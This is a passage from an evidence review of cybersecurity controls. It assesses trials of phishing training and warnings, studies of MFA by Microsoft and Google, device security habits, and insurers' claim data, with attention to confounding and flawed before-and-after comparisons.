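The oldest of these trials fits that explanation. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three messages to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC, during 2011. People in the control group who clicked got a reminder, a notice that they had fallen for a phishing message, but no lesson. Among people who clicked in the first round, 34% of those who saw a lesson and 36% of the control group clicked again in the second, a difference well within chance. At UC San Diego, where the control group saw only an error page, trained staff did slightly better. The reminder explanation does not fit the 15-month trial, because its control group received no reminder and still did better than the trained half.

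If training works mainly by reminding people, a short message might be enough. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026) describes a trial of such a message at a large Norwegian hospital. Staff were randomly assigned one of two questionnaires, one of which included a message meant to make them notice conflicts between their security beliefs and their behaviour. In a simulated attack soon afterwards, 14 of the 32 people who had seen the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who had answered the other version (65%). With groups this small, the data are consistent with both no effect and a reduction of more than 40 percentage points. The planned statistical test, which also included 753 staff who had answered neither questionnaire, found no significant difference.

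### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Companies that sell training often cite the fall in a customer's click rate after training began as evidence that it works. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun noted that one industry report credited training with such improvements but gave no results from a controlled experiment.

The trial in Washington shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. The share of employees who clicked fell from 60% in the first round to 32% in the second. Untrained employees improved just as much as trained ones, but without a control group, the organisation could have credited training with cutting clicks by almost half. Much of the fall was probably due to the change of lure. The first message seemed to come from the organisation's own timecard system, and the second from outside, with a link to what looked like a newspaper article.

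The improvement seems even larger if we look only at the people who clicked the first time, because their click rate fell from 100% to about a third. But some of them had just been careless for a moment, and such people tend to do better next time with or without training, an effect called regression to the mean.

An employer could produce almost any trend in click rates by choosing which messages to send. At UC San Diego, sending the vacation-policy message in January and the login message in June would have made the click rate fall by 94%. Even messages on similar themes can differ widely. A message about enrolling for benefits fooled 7.6% of recipients, while the one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation with a target click rate of, say, 2% can meet it by sending messages that are easy to spot.

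In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun had tested only voluntary training, and Tóth and colleagues wanted to know whether compulsory training would do better. Employees who failed a simulated attack had to complete a short course before going back to work. The researchers report that successful attacks halved within six months. Training may have caused the fall, but the study can't show that it did, because every employee was subject to the training, which left no control group, and the mix of messages varied. Success rates for the 31 messages ranged from 0% to 36%. The researchers sent the most successful message to only two of their 30 groups of employees and some of the others to more than 20, so the rate in any month depended partly on which messages went out.

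Comparing employees who received lessons with colleagues who did not has the opposite bias, because the lessons go to people who click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 records from 17 simulated campaigns at a US university. Staff who had clicked on one message, and so had seen a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for staff who had not clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people are more prone to clicking than others. After allowing for lasting differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of a click on the next message by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

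Everyone who clicked at this university saw a lesson, so even the adjusted figure combines the effect of the lesson with the effect of having clicked. Separating the two requires a control group of people who clicked but received no lesson. The same study found almost no repeat clicking after some lesson designs, such as those with a clear appeal to report suspicious messages. This could be a useful lead, but each lesson followed only one lure, so the effect of its design is hard to separate from the effect of the lure.

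UC San Diego Health used Proofpoint's platform for its simulated attacks and lessons. Proofpoint has acknowledged on its blog that large evaluations with random assignment and control groups found "almost zero efficacy". A vendor has little reason to concede this unless the evidence is hard to dispute.

### Trials of warnings and filters

Researchers have also run randomised trials of other controls against phishing, and some of these controls did much better than training. In the 15-month trial, researchers also randomly assigned whether employees saw a warning above each simulated message. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and a third group, whose warning listed the reasons for suspicion, clicked 1,289 times. The difference between the short and detailed warnings was not significant.

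*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) compared 11 anti-phishing measures at a German university hospital. The hospital randomly assigned about 7,000 accounts to a control group or one of 11 groups, each with one measure. In May 2024 it sent all of them a fake offer of a cafeteria voucher, and the researchers counted how many people tried to log in on the linked fake page.

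| Measure | Trial | Outcome | Change compared with no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded training | Ho and colleagues | Clicks | About 12% fewer |
| Voluntary training page | Lain and colleagues | Clicks | 16% more |
| Warning above the message | Lain and colleagues | Clicks | 64% to 67% fewer |
| Delivery to the spam folder, or an explicit warning banner | Tolsdorf and colleagues | Login attempts | 81% to 94% fewer |
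| Links disabled | Tolsdorf and colleagues | Login attempts | 61% fewer |
| Warning page after the click | Tolsdorf and colleagues | Login attempts | 44% fewer |
| "External" tag in the subject line or sender field alone | Tolsdorf and colleagues | Login attempts | No clear effect |

The comparison is unfair to training in one respect. The researchers knew which messages were fake and could mark all of them, whereas a real mail filter has to recognise a phishing message before it can move it or add an explicit warning. If a filter recognises half of the phishing messages that arrive, a warning that cuts clicks by 65% reduces total clicks by only about a third. Filters also flag some legitimate messages, so people learn to ignore the warnings. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not track these false alarms, and they describe their results as probably an upper limit. Training is supposed to help with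 the messages that the filter misses, which carry no warning.

Even so, a reduction of a third is much larger than any the large trials found for training. Many organisations tag all mail from outside as "external", but the tag had a clear effect only when it appeared as a banner in the message or when the hospital tagged several parts of the email at once.

### Reports from staff

Employees can help even if some of them fall for a phishing message, because a single quick report may let the security team remove it from everyone else's inbox. During the 15-month trial, the company added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated messages came within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun estimate that if attackers sent the same message to 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would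 very probably arrive within five minutes.

In the last five months of the trial, employees also used the button to report 918 real phishing emails, and the researchers identified 252 large campaigns from the reports of malicious mail. About two thirds of all reports were correct. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department with one or two a day.

At the financial company, the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 messages that received both, but training did not significantly increase the share of people who reported. These results are a good argument for a report button, but a weaker one for training. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so they may have missed a benefit of embedded training at their hospital.

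### From a click to a breach

A click is not a breach, so click counts exaggerate the danger, but only modestly. In an earlier round at the German hospital, 31% of staff clicked and 26% went on to use the fake login page, so about 85% of those who clicked took the next step. Training also did poorly in the 15-month trial when measured by dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling code in an attachment. The trained half took 2,730 of these actions and the untrained half 2,155.

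None of these trials measured what a real attacker could have done next, but if an attacker needs only one success, a small reduction in clicks offers little protection. Tolsdorf and colleagues estimated that each message had a 6.5% chance of leading someone to use the login page within 12 hours, so 69 delivered messages would give a 99% chance of at least one success. If training reduced that 6.5% chance by a tenth, which is close to the effect at UC San Diego, the attacker would need 77 messages instead of 69.

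## Observational studies of accounts and devices

MFA is meant to stop attackers from logging in with phished passwords, which is how those passwords do most of their harm. Employers rarely assign MFA at random, so most of the evidence comes from observational studies, in which researchers compare accounts or devices without assigning controls to them. Microsoft and Google each ran a large observational study of accounts that use their own login systems.

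### Microsoft's comparison of accounts

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often attackers took over commercial accounts on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations. Employers and other institutions give these accounts to their staff and customers. Microsoft reviewed some of the accounts between April and September 2022 because of suspicious activity. Specialists read the logs of a sample of sessions and decided whether an attacker had got in.

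Most compromised accounts never reach a reviewer, so Meyer and colleagues estimated the total from the confirmed cases, with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported behaviour such as drug use. If reviewers confirm N cases and these are a share π of all cases, the total is about N ÷ π. Meyer and colleagues estimated π from random samples of accounts.

| Accounts | Confirmed compromises | Estimated π | Estimated total | Share of all such accounts |
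|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 2.2% to 3.0% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 0.18% to 0.26% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The relative risk is 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071, or 0.0078, which is a reduction of 99.2%.

This result depends heavily on π. Meyer and colleagues multiply the confirmed cases by about 39 for accounts with MFA and by about 466 for accounts without it. They do not explain why reviewers would catch a compromised account twelve times as often if it had MFA, though there may be a good reason, such as closer monitoring at organisations that use MFA. If the multiplier were the same for both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. That is still a large effect, but about twelve times as many attacks would get past MFA as the published figure implies.

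The organisations also chose which accounts had MFA. Organisations that require it may have better passwords and fewer forgotten accounts, which would make MFA look better than it is. Others may require it only for their most attacked accounts, which would make it look worse. Meyer and colleagues did not adjust for either. Even so, the accounts without MFA would have to be run extraordinarily badly in other ways to explain a hundredfold difference.

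A second part of the study looked at 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. Of these, 7,861 had MFA and were targeted by attackers using the correct password. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. There was no comparison group, so 98.6% is the reduction in risk only if every attack would otherwise have succeeded, which is a fair approximation when the attacker has the password.

Authenticator apps failed in about 1% of these cases and text messages in 1.66%, so apps stopped 99.0% of attacks and text messages stopped 98.3%. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, which is easy to misread. The figure means that apps had about 41% fewer failures.

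### Google's study of login challenges

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) started from known attacks instead of all accounts. It studied login challenges, the extra checks that Google requires when a login looks suspicious. Some challenges use the same methods as MFA, such as a code sent to a phone, while others only ask for a fact about the user.

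The researchers took three groups of attacks from early 2018 and looked up how Google's systems had responded:

- 300,000 challenges to automated programs, or bots, which try passwords on a huge scale;
- 50,867 challenges to people using passwords stolen by phishing;
- 453 challenges to attackers who had singled out their victims, on 214 accounts.

The table gives the share of attacks prevented. An attack counted as prevented if the attacker did not pass the challenge, including when the attacker gave up or tried to switch to another challenge. Doerfler and colleagues left out results based on fewer than ten cases.

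| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to approve the login on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | – |
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Give the last login location | 100% | 10% | – |

People often quote this study as showing that device-based challenges stop 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Those are the lowest results in the device-based group, and they come from different methods. Prompts did considerably better than text messages against targeted attackers. One likely reason is that a prompt, unlike a texted code, shows where the login is coming from and on what kind of device, so the user may notice that something is wrong.

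In both studies, app prompts protected accounts better than text messages. App codes also did better in Microsoft's data, but Google's data don't clearly show this, because the 94% for app codes has a margin of error of seven percentage points either way.

These rates apply to single challenges, and an attacker can try again. Targeted accounts faced about two challenges on average. If a text message stops 76% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes two has a 42% chance of getting in. Doerfler and colleagues also measured protection by account, counting every successful login by an attacker, including those where no challenge appeared. By that measure, Google's whole system stopped 92% of attacks that began with phishing.

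### How the mix of attacks sets the headline figure

A single figure for MFA is an average over different kinds of attack, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose that 97% of attacks come from bots, 2% from phishing and 1% from targeted attackers. With Google's rates, text messages would stop

0.97 × 100% + 0.02 × 96% + 0.01 × 76% = 99.7%.

If half the attacks were phishing and half were targeted, the same text messages would stop 86% of them. In the first mix, asking for the phone number on file would stop 98% of attacks, even though it stops only a quarter of phishing attacks.

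The first mix is plausible. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports Microsoft's 2025 finding that more than 97% of attacks on accounts were password attacks. According to the security company SOCRadar, these were attempts to guess passwords, and more sophisticated methods, including those that get around MFA, made up less than 3%. Microsoft could therefore still say in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That figure may be right for all attempts combined but much too high for an organisation targeted by skilled attackers.

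The number of attempts is also a poor measure of harm. Guessing passwords takes almost no effort and nearly always fails, so the 3% of attempts that use other methods could easily account for a much larger share of the accounts that attackers break into.

### What Microsoft and Google could not observe

In Microsoft's study, scaling up the confirmed cases can correct for accounts that nobody reviewed, but not for takeovers that reviewers would not recognise. If attackers who get past MFA are also better at looking like the real user, the study will have missed a larger share of their takeovers, and its estimate of MFA's effectiveness will be too high. In Google's study, some bots may only have checked whether a password worked and never attempted the challenge, so the 100% result probably overstates how well challenges would stop a bot that tried to pass them.

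Neither study followed attackers after they logged in, so neither measured stolen data or lost money. An administrator's account can be more useful to an attacker than a thousand ordinary ones, and attackers often use one account to get into others. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that attackers collected further credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts. Account studies also don't count attackers who get in by other routes, which is one reason MFA's effect looks smaller in data on whole organisations.

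The companies have an interest in the results too. The Microsoft study's six authors all worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes the authenticator app that performed best. Five of the Google study's seven authors worked for Google. Outsiders can't repeat either analysis without the companies' private data. Google published some unflattering results about its own challenges, which makes its study somewhat easier to trust. The Microsoft paper is harder to assess because it doesn't report the sizes of its random samples or how it judged which accounts in them were compromised.

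### How attackers responded

Doerfler and colleagues called their results a snapshot of an arms race, and attackers were already adapting at the time. In a 2018 conference talk, the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka presented evidence that attackers had begun collecting the answers to login challenges along with passwords. Other attackers pass a victim's code to the real site before it expires, persuade the victim to approve a login, or take over a session after the victim has logged in. By 2024, 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA, and Microsoft was reporting that attackers bypassed it by placing themselves between the user and the real site, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*.

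One obvious way to track this is the share of compromised accounts that had MFA. It was about 0.1% in 2019 and 0.8% in Meyer and colleagues' data for 2022. That looks like an eightfold loss of protection, but the use of MFA had grown more than fivefold in the meantime. The 2022 estimates imply that about half of all accounts had it, so the figure for 2019 was probably a tenth or less. With coverage c and efficacy e, and equal risk otherwise, the share of compromises that happen despite MFA is

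c × (1 − e) ÷ [c × (1 − e) + (1 − c)].

If e stays at 99.2% and c rises from 10% to 52%, this share rises from about 0.1% to 0.8%. Wider adoption alone would therefore explain the whole change.

By the same formula, if MFA stops 99% of attacks, accounts with MFA make up 1% of compromises when half of all accounts have it, 8% when 90% do, and 50% when 99% do. So when incident responders find in newer reports that many of the accounts they investigated had MFA, it may mean that attackers have learned to bypass it, or only that nearly everyone now has it. Readers can't tell which unless the responders also publish the share of all accounts that have MFA.

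Microsoft's recent incident data are inconclusive. Phishing began 23% of the intrusions its responders investigated between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security. Part of the increase could come from a change in how responders classified incidents, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* reports that social engineering, apparently a separate category, fell from 15% to 7%. Together the two rose from 22% to 30%. These figures are shares of investigated intrusions, and they don't show how many victims had MFA or whether the phishing was aimed at a login.

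Even so, the older percentages are probably too high now. Microsoft warns that AI lets attackers personalise every phishing message, so that bulk attackers can work more like targeted ones. If bulk attackers also become as good as targeted ones at obtaining codes, the share of their attacks that text-message codes block would fall from the 96% Google found for bulk phishing towards the 76% it found for targeted attacks.

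### Phishing-resistant methods

Security keys and passkeys close the most common gap. A security key is a small physical device, and a passkey does the same job from a phone or computer. Both check the address of the site requesting the login and respond only to the real one, so a fake page gets nothing it can use, even if the victim is fooled.

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards. The case for them rests much more on how they work than on counts of attacks. In Google's data, security keys stopped every phishing attack, but the sample was so small that the margin of error was 28 percentage points. Only two targeted attacks encountered a security key, and both failed. Doerfler and colleagues call keys the only 100% guarantee against remote password theft, but that claim is too strong for so few cases.

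Keys also protect only the login, so they don't help if malware takes over an open session or an attacker persuades support staff to reset the account. If an organisation lets users who lose their key log in with a texted code instead, it is still exposed to attacks on the code.

Stronger login methods can be harder to use. Among people enrolled in two-factor login at Google, 82% of text-message challenges succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 67% of security-key challenges. Ordinary users did worse than these enrolled users. Google (2019) explained that it did not challenge every login partly because 38% of users in an experiment did not have their phone with them. Over 97% of people get in within a week, but an employer whose staff can't log in immediately will be tempted to make exceptions, which reduce coverage.

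High coverage is possible, at least for a company with Microsoft's resources. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 99.97% coverage for phishing-resistant MFA in the company's own environment.

### Security habits on a university network

For devices, the closest counterpart is *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security* (DeKoven, Randall and colleagues, 2019), a study of student computers at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers monitored the traffic of 15,291 laptops and desktops in university housing for six months in 2018. They used the traffic to work out which programs each computer ran and how quickly it downloaded updates. They counted a computer as compromised if the campus detection system caught it behaving like an infected machine, for example by contacting a server that controls malware. By this measure, 4.5% of the computers were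 compromised.

Some results fit the usual advice. Windows computers had a compromise rate of 7.0%, compared with 1.9% for Macs, which makes them 3.7 times as likely to be compromised. DeKoven and colleagues give this figure as 3.9, which is the odds ratio. Computers that used file-sharing networks had a compromise rate of 13%, compared with 3% for the rest.

Other results went against it:

- Windows computers with antivirus software had a compromise rate of 7%, and those without it 4%.
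- Computers with a password manager, a program that stores a different password for each site, had a rate of 8%, and those without one 4%.
- Compromised and clean Windows computers downloaded updates equally fast, with a median delay of zero days in both groups.
- Compromised computers installed updates to the Chrome browser slightly sooner than clean ones, after 14.4 days on average instead of 15.4.

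This finding is not a good reason to uninstall antivirus software, because the study could count only the infections that the software had failed to stop. People who spend more time online are also more exposed, and may install more software of every kind. Compromised computers contacted a median of 1,137 different web addresses over unencrypted connections, compared with 705 for clean ones. In a statistical model that included all the habits, visits to computer-game sites predicted compromise better than any security practice did.

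The Chrome result may have cause and effect reversed. DeKoven and colleagues looked separately at computers that had installed updates both before and after being compromised. These computers took 18.9 days on average to update before the compromise and 14.2 days afterwards, so the owners, or whoever cleaned up the machines, seem to have become more careful. Before the compromise, they were slower to update than the average clean computer, as you would expect if the standard advice is right. This comparison covers only some of the compromised machines, but it shows that a study that ignores timing can get the direction of an effect wrong.

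The study does not overturn the case for patching. DeKoven and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of roughly 5,000 computers and one of more than 600,000, in which poorly updated computers were infected more often. Their own sample was mostly undergraduates, whose computers largely updated themselves, so Windows updating varied too little to reveal much about its effect on infection.

Password-manager users had twice the compromise rate of non-users, although password managers almost certainly don't infect computers. Differences between people can therefore produce a twofold effect on their own, so an observational study that finds a control halves the risk shows little unless it accounts for those differences. MFA's effect on account takeovers is far larger than twofold, whether the true reduction is 91% or 99%. But few controls have effects that large, and serious losses are much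 rarer than stolen logins.

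## Insurance claims and network scans of whole organisations

Insurers see the serious losses that studies of accounts and devices miss. They have thousands of customers and know how much each one claimed, and many now record which controls a customer had before any claim. Their data and data from companies that sell security ratings are the main evidence on how controls relate to losses across a whole organisation.

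### How analysts link controls to claims

An insurer can scan a firm from outside, without the firm's help. Software finds the firm's internet addresses and records what an attacker could also see, such as open network ports, outdated programs and the brand of mail server. A scan may also detect the firm's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect to the internal network remotely. Rating companies scan many firms this way and sell the results as scores. One of them, Bitsight, measures how many of a firm's systems have important vulnerabilities and how quickly the firm fixes them, according to Intelligent Insurer.

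A scan can't show whether staff have had training or who has administrator rights, so insurers and brokers also use questionnaires. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, has one with hundreds of questions. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour describe a trade-off between scans, which give good data about part of a network, and questionnaires, which give poor data about all of it.

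The analyst then matches each firm to its claims and compares the claim rates of firms with and without a given control. The order of events matters, as the study of student computers showed. The insurer At-Bay says in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that it can link incidents to data on the victim's technology from before the incident.

Insurance claims are a better outcome to study than infections because they are closer to real harm and have a dollar amount. In 2025, At-Bay's average ransomware claim cost $508,000, while the average claim that began with an email cost $109,000. A study that counted each as one infected device would miss this difference.

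Some claims do not result from a failure of the policyholder's security. In 2025, 14% of At-Bay's claims began with an attack on a vendor or customer, and others were lawsuits over tracking tools on websites. Coalition (2026), an insurer with over 100,000 policyholders, reports that 64% of its closed claims left the policyholder with nothing to pay out of pocket.

Definitions of an event also vary. In Marsh McLennan's data, 9.6% of firms had an event in a single year, partly because the company counts notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. Coalition's claim rate for 2025 was 1.54%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

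Most small firms are missing from these data. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance.

### A ranking from 18 studies

Woods and Seymour looked for studies of real systems facing real attackers that related security controls to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. They found 18, with 11 from industry and 7 from academia, and extracted 128 variables, each with a number describing how it related to the outcome.

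They could not average the numbers because the studies used different designs and defined the controls differently. Instead, they grouped similar variables and looked for the ones that consistently ranked near the top across studies. Their ranking is therefore a judgement about consistency and doesn't measure how much better the first control is than the second.

Reducing the attack surface came first. The attack surface is everything in an organisation's systems that an outside attacker can reach. Ways to reduce it include closing unneeded ports and hardening, which means replacing weak default settings with secure ones. The academic studies supported this finding. Nagle and colleagues (2017) followed the networks of Fortune 500 companies and found that the number of open ports predicted several signs of compromise.

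Patch cadence, or how quickly an organisation installs fixes, was the second-best predictor of claims in the data from Bitsight and Marsh McLennan. Only Bitsight's overall score, which itself includes patch cadence, predicted them better. Patch cadence also ranked second in data from SecurityScorecard, a competing rating company.

The table gives the main results from insurers, brokers and rating companies. The hardening, administrator and MFA figures come from Marsh McLennan's own report, and the rest are as Woods and Seymour quote them.

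| Source | Firms with this feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan | Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 82% less likely to have a claim or notice |
| Marsh McLennan | Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 66% less likely |
| Marsh McLennan | MFA for remote, administrator and sensitive access | 31% less likely |
| Coalition | Software that its maker no longer supports | 3.69 times as likely to claim |
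| Coalition | An unresolved critical vulnerability | 33% more likely to claim |
| Coalition | A Fortinet device exposed to the internet | 3 times as likely to claim |
| Bitsight | Pulse Secure VPN software | 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware |
| At-Bay | Microsoft Exchange email | Claim rate of 0.19%, against 0.12% for all firms |
| At-Bay | Google's cloud email | Claim rate of 0.07%, against 0.12% for all firms |

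Gandal and colleagues (2023) surveyed firms in Israel about their controls and the attacks they had suffered in the past year. Using six easy controls together was associated with a fall in the share of firms attacked from 80% to 42%. The controls were a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor login, EDR, encryption and avoiding unsupported software. Gandal and colleagues did not report each control's separate effect, so a firm that can adopt only two learns little about which to choose.

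### What Marsh McLennan's figures measure

The largest effect in the table comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which combined questionnaire answers with claims and notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated a "signal strength", the probability of an event among firms without the control divided by the probability among firms with it. Hardening scored 5.58, managed administrator rights 2.92, advanced endpoint security (an earlier form of EDR) 2.23 and MFA 1.44.

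These figures are inverted relative risks, not odds ratios. Each divides the rate of events among firms without a control by the rate among firms with it. This is easy to miss because Woods and Seymour say that most of the studies they reviewed calculated odds ratios, and they give Marsh McLennan's definition only in a footnote. The choice of measure would hardly matter for Coalition's data, because few of its policyholders claim, but it matters a great deal for Marsh McLennan's. There, 9.6% of firms had an event, and 96% answered yes to the hardening question. If both figures describe the same firms, about 8% of those with hardening had an event and about 45% of those without. The odds ratio would then be about 9.4.

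A 45% chance of an event in one year is very high, and it comes from the 4% of firms that answered no. Marsh McLennan doesn't say how many firms took part. If there were 1,000, only 40 would have lacked hardening, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 3.7 to 8.4.

Those few firms were probably unusual in other ways. The question was whether the firm's configuration tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". Nearly every large organisation has such tools, and one that doesn't use them may not be managing its computers centrally. If so, it would probably also patch slowly and miss intrusions. The result is good evidence that badly run networks get breached, but much weaker evidence that hardening systems would cut risk by 82% at a firm with ordinary management.

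### The MFA puzzle

Of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour took from this study, MFA had the weakest association with claims, even though it stops around 99% of attacks on individual accounts. Firms that required MFA for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 31% less likely to have an event. The ratios were lower for each question alone, at 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data. Taken literally, ratios below 1 mean that firms with the control had more events. Marsh McLennan sensibly treats the result for administrator accounts as no discernible effect, but the 1.25 for remote access may be no more meaningful.

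Woods and Seymour suggest that some of MFA's efficacy gets lost when a firm rolls it out unevenly. Take again the company with 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and suppose that MFA cuts that chance by 99%, to 0.01%. If compromises are independent, the chance of at least one when 950 accounts have MFA and 50 don't is

1 − 0.9999⁹⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.45.

| Accounts with MFA | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
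|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

Leaving one account in twenty unprotected makes at least one compromise almost five times as likely, assuming that accounts are compromised independently. They may not be, because one phishing campaign can catch several people, and an attacker inside one account can use it to reach others. If compromises cluster in this way, the chance of at least one is lower for the same expected number. The chance is higher if attackers look for the unprotected accounts.

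At 90% coverage, the firm is about a third less likely to have a compromised account than it would be with no MFA. Most compromised accounts don't lead to a claim, so the similarity to Marsh McLennan's 31% is misleading. If each compromised account had a 1% chance of leading to a claim, a firm without MFA would have a 9.5% chance of a claim, close to the real rate in Marsh McLennan's data. With 95% coverage, its chance would be about 0.6%, a reduction of 94%. Gaps in coverage alone therefore can't explain a reduction as small as 31%, unless they are much larger than this or attackers seek them out.

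A simpler explanation is that many claims begin in ways that MFA can't prevent. If a third of claims start with a stolen login, and a firm's MFA stops 94% of those, the firm will have 31% fewer claims. A third is plausible given At-Bay's 2025 data, in which 52% of claims began with email, often a fraudulent request for payment, and only 24% began with remote access. Some of the remote-access attacks probably exploited a flaw in the VPN itself, where MFA may not help.

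Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh McLennan's clients face tougher attackers because many of the clients are large. This probably explains part of the lower benefit, but text-message codes still stopped 76% of targeted attacks in Google's study, so tougher attackers alone would not reduce the benefit to 31%.

Three problems with the comparison would make MFA look less useful than it is. First, a firm that required MFA for all but one of its remote systems should have answered no to the question about remote access, so the study partly compares full MFA with nearly full MFA. Second, some of the firms that answered yes were probably wrong. Third, insurers were more likely to refuse cover to firms that lacked a control they wanted, so firms that got cover without MFA may have had other strengths.

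### Confounding

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both whether an organisation has a control and whether it suffers an incident. This can make the control look more or less effective than it is. Organisation size is one of the most important confounders.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017) studied abuse at web-hosting companies, such as phishing sites on their servers. The number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company with a million websites will host more phishing sites than one with a thousand, even if it is better run. The larger company will also have more open ports, so researchers who ignored size could mistake the ports for the cause of the extra phishing.

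The 3% is about a tenth of the variation that size left unexplained, and it may understate how much security matters, because outside measurements are a crude guide to how well a company runs its servers. But the result weakens the case for putting attack surface first. Woods and Seymour count size as attack surface that a firm can't reduce without shrinking its business, and they cite the hosting study and a similar result for revenue as evidence that attack surface is the strongest predictor. Neither result shows that closing ports would prevent incidents. The evidence for measures a firm can take, from the studies of ports, risky services and hardening, is less impressive.

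Company size also has a large effect in insurance data. In 2025, At-Bay's customers with revenues above $100 million claimed 6.7 times as often as those with revenues below $25 million. Any control or product that is more common in large firms will therefore be associated with more claims unless the analyst adjusts for size.

The quality of a firm's security team can have the opposite effect and make a control look too good. That is probably why firms with MFA pay ransoms less often, as mentioned earlier. Arete and Cyentia, the security companies behind that finding, also found that having backups made no significant difference to whether a firm paid, even though backups are meant for restoring files. Firms that were able to recover did pay less often (65% against 84%). A firm can have backups that it can't restore, so having them may be a weaker sign that it will avoid paying than having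 an unrelated control that well-run firms tend to have.

Marsh McLennan found that firms that sent their staff simulated phishing messages at least once a year were 43% less likely to have an event. But in the trial at UC San Diego Health, training reduced clicks by only about 12%, and clicks lead to only some claims. Most of the 43% therefore probably comes from other things these firms do, or from the kinds of firms they are. If so, such differences between firms could also account for all of MFA's 31%, or for the 36% that Marsh McLennan found for a form of email filtering.

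Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately, without adjusting for the other controls or for firm size. It warns readers not to multiply the results, because firms that have one control tend to have others. Multiplying its ten highest scores would suggest that a firm with all ten controls is almost 2,000 times safer than a firm with none.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because attacks can increase faster than defences improve. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, because businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as they were five years ago. That increase doesn't show that the extra spending failed, because businesses might have suffered even more incidents without it.

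### How stable the rankings are

Marsh McLennan published a new ranking in August 2025. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the top five were:

1. hardening;
2. EDR;
3. logging and monitoring;
4. staff training and phishing tests;
5. planning for incidents.

MFA was not among them. Patching and the management of administrator rights, which had both been in the top five in 2023, were also missing. Marsh McLennan's first version of the announcement left out hardening and put incident planning fourth. The trade magazine Risk & Insurance reported that incident planning topped the list.

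Incident planning is new to the ranking partly because the 2023 study covered only controls that its analysts expected to have a large effect on how often incidents happen, and a response plan is meant to limit the damage afterwards. In the new data, firms that regularly rehearse their response were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning leads firms to improve their other controls. Another possibility is that only firms with a capable security team find time for rehearsals. If so, a firm that added rehearsals and changed nothing else would gain much less.

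The share of firms with EDR rose from 82% to 91% between the two studies, and MFA adoption reached 90% to 100%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that because of this, having MFA now distinguishes firms from each other less than it did.

The ranking helps an insurer predict which customers will claim, but a firm wants to know what would happen if it changed its controls. If every firm had MFA, knowing that a firm had it would not help predict whether that firm would claim, even if MFA were preventing most attacks, so a low place in the ranking is no reason to switch MFA off.

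High adoption of a control leaves very few firms without it for comparison, so chance and the peculiarities of those firms have more influence on the result. It doesn't automatically produce a low score, since hardening ranked first in 2023 with 96% adoption.

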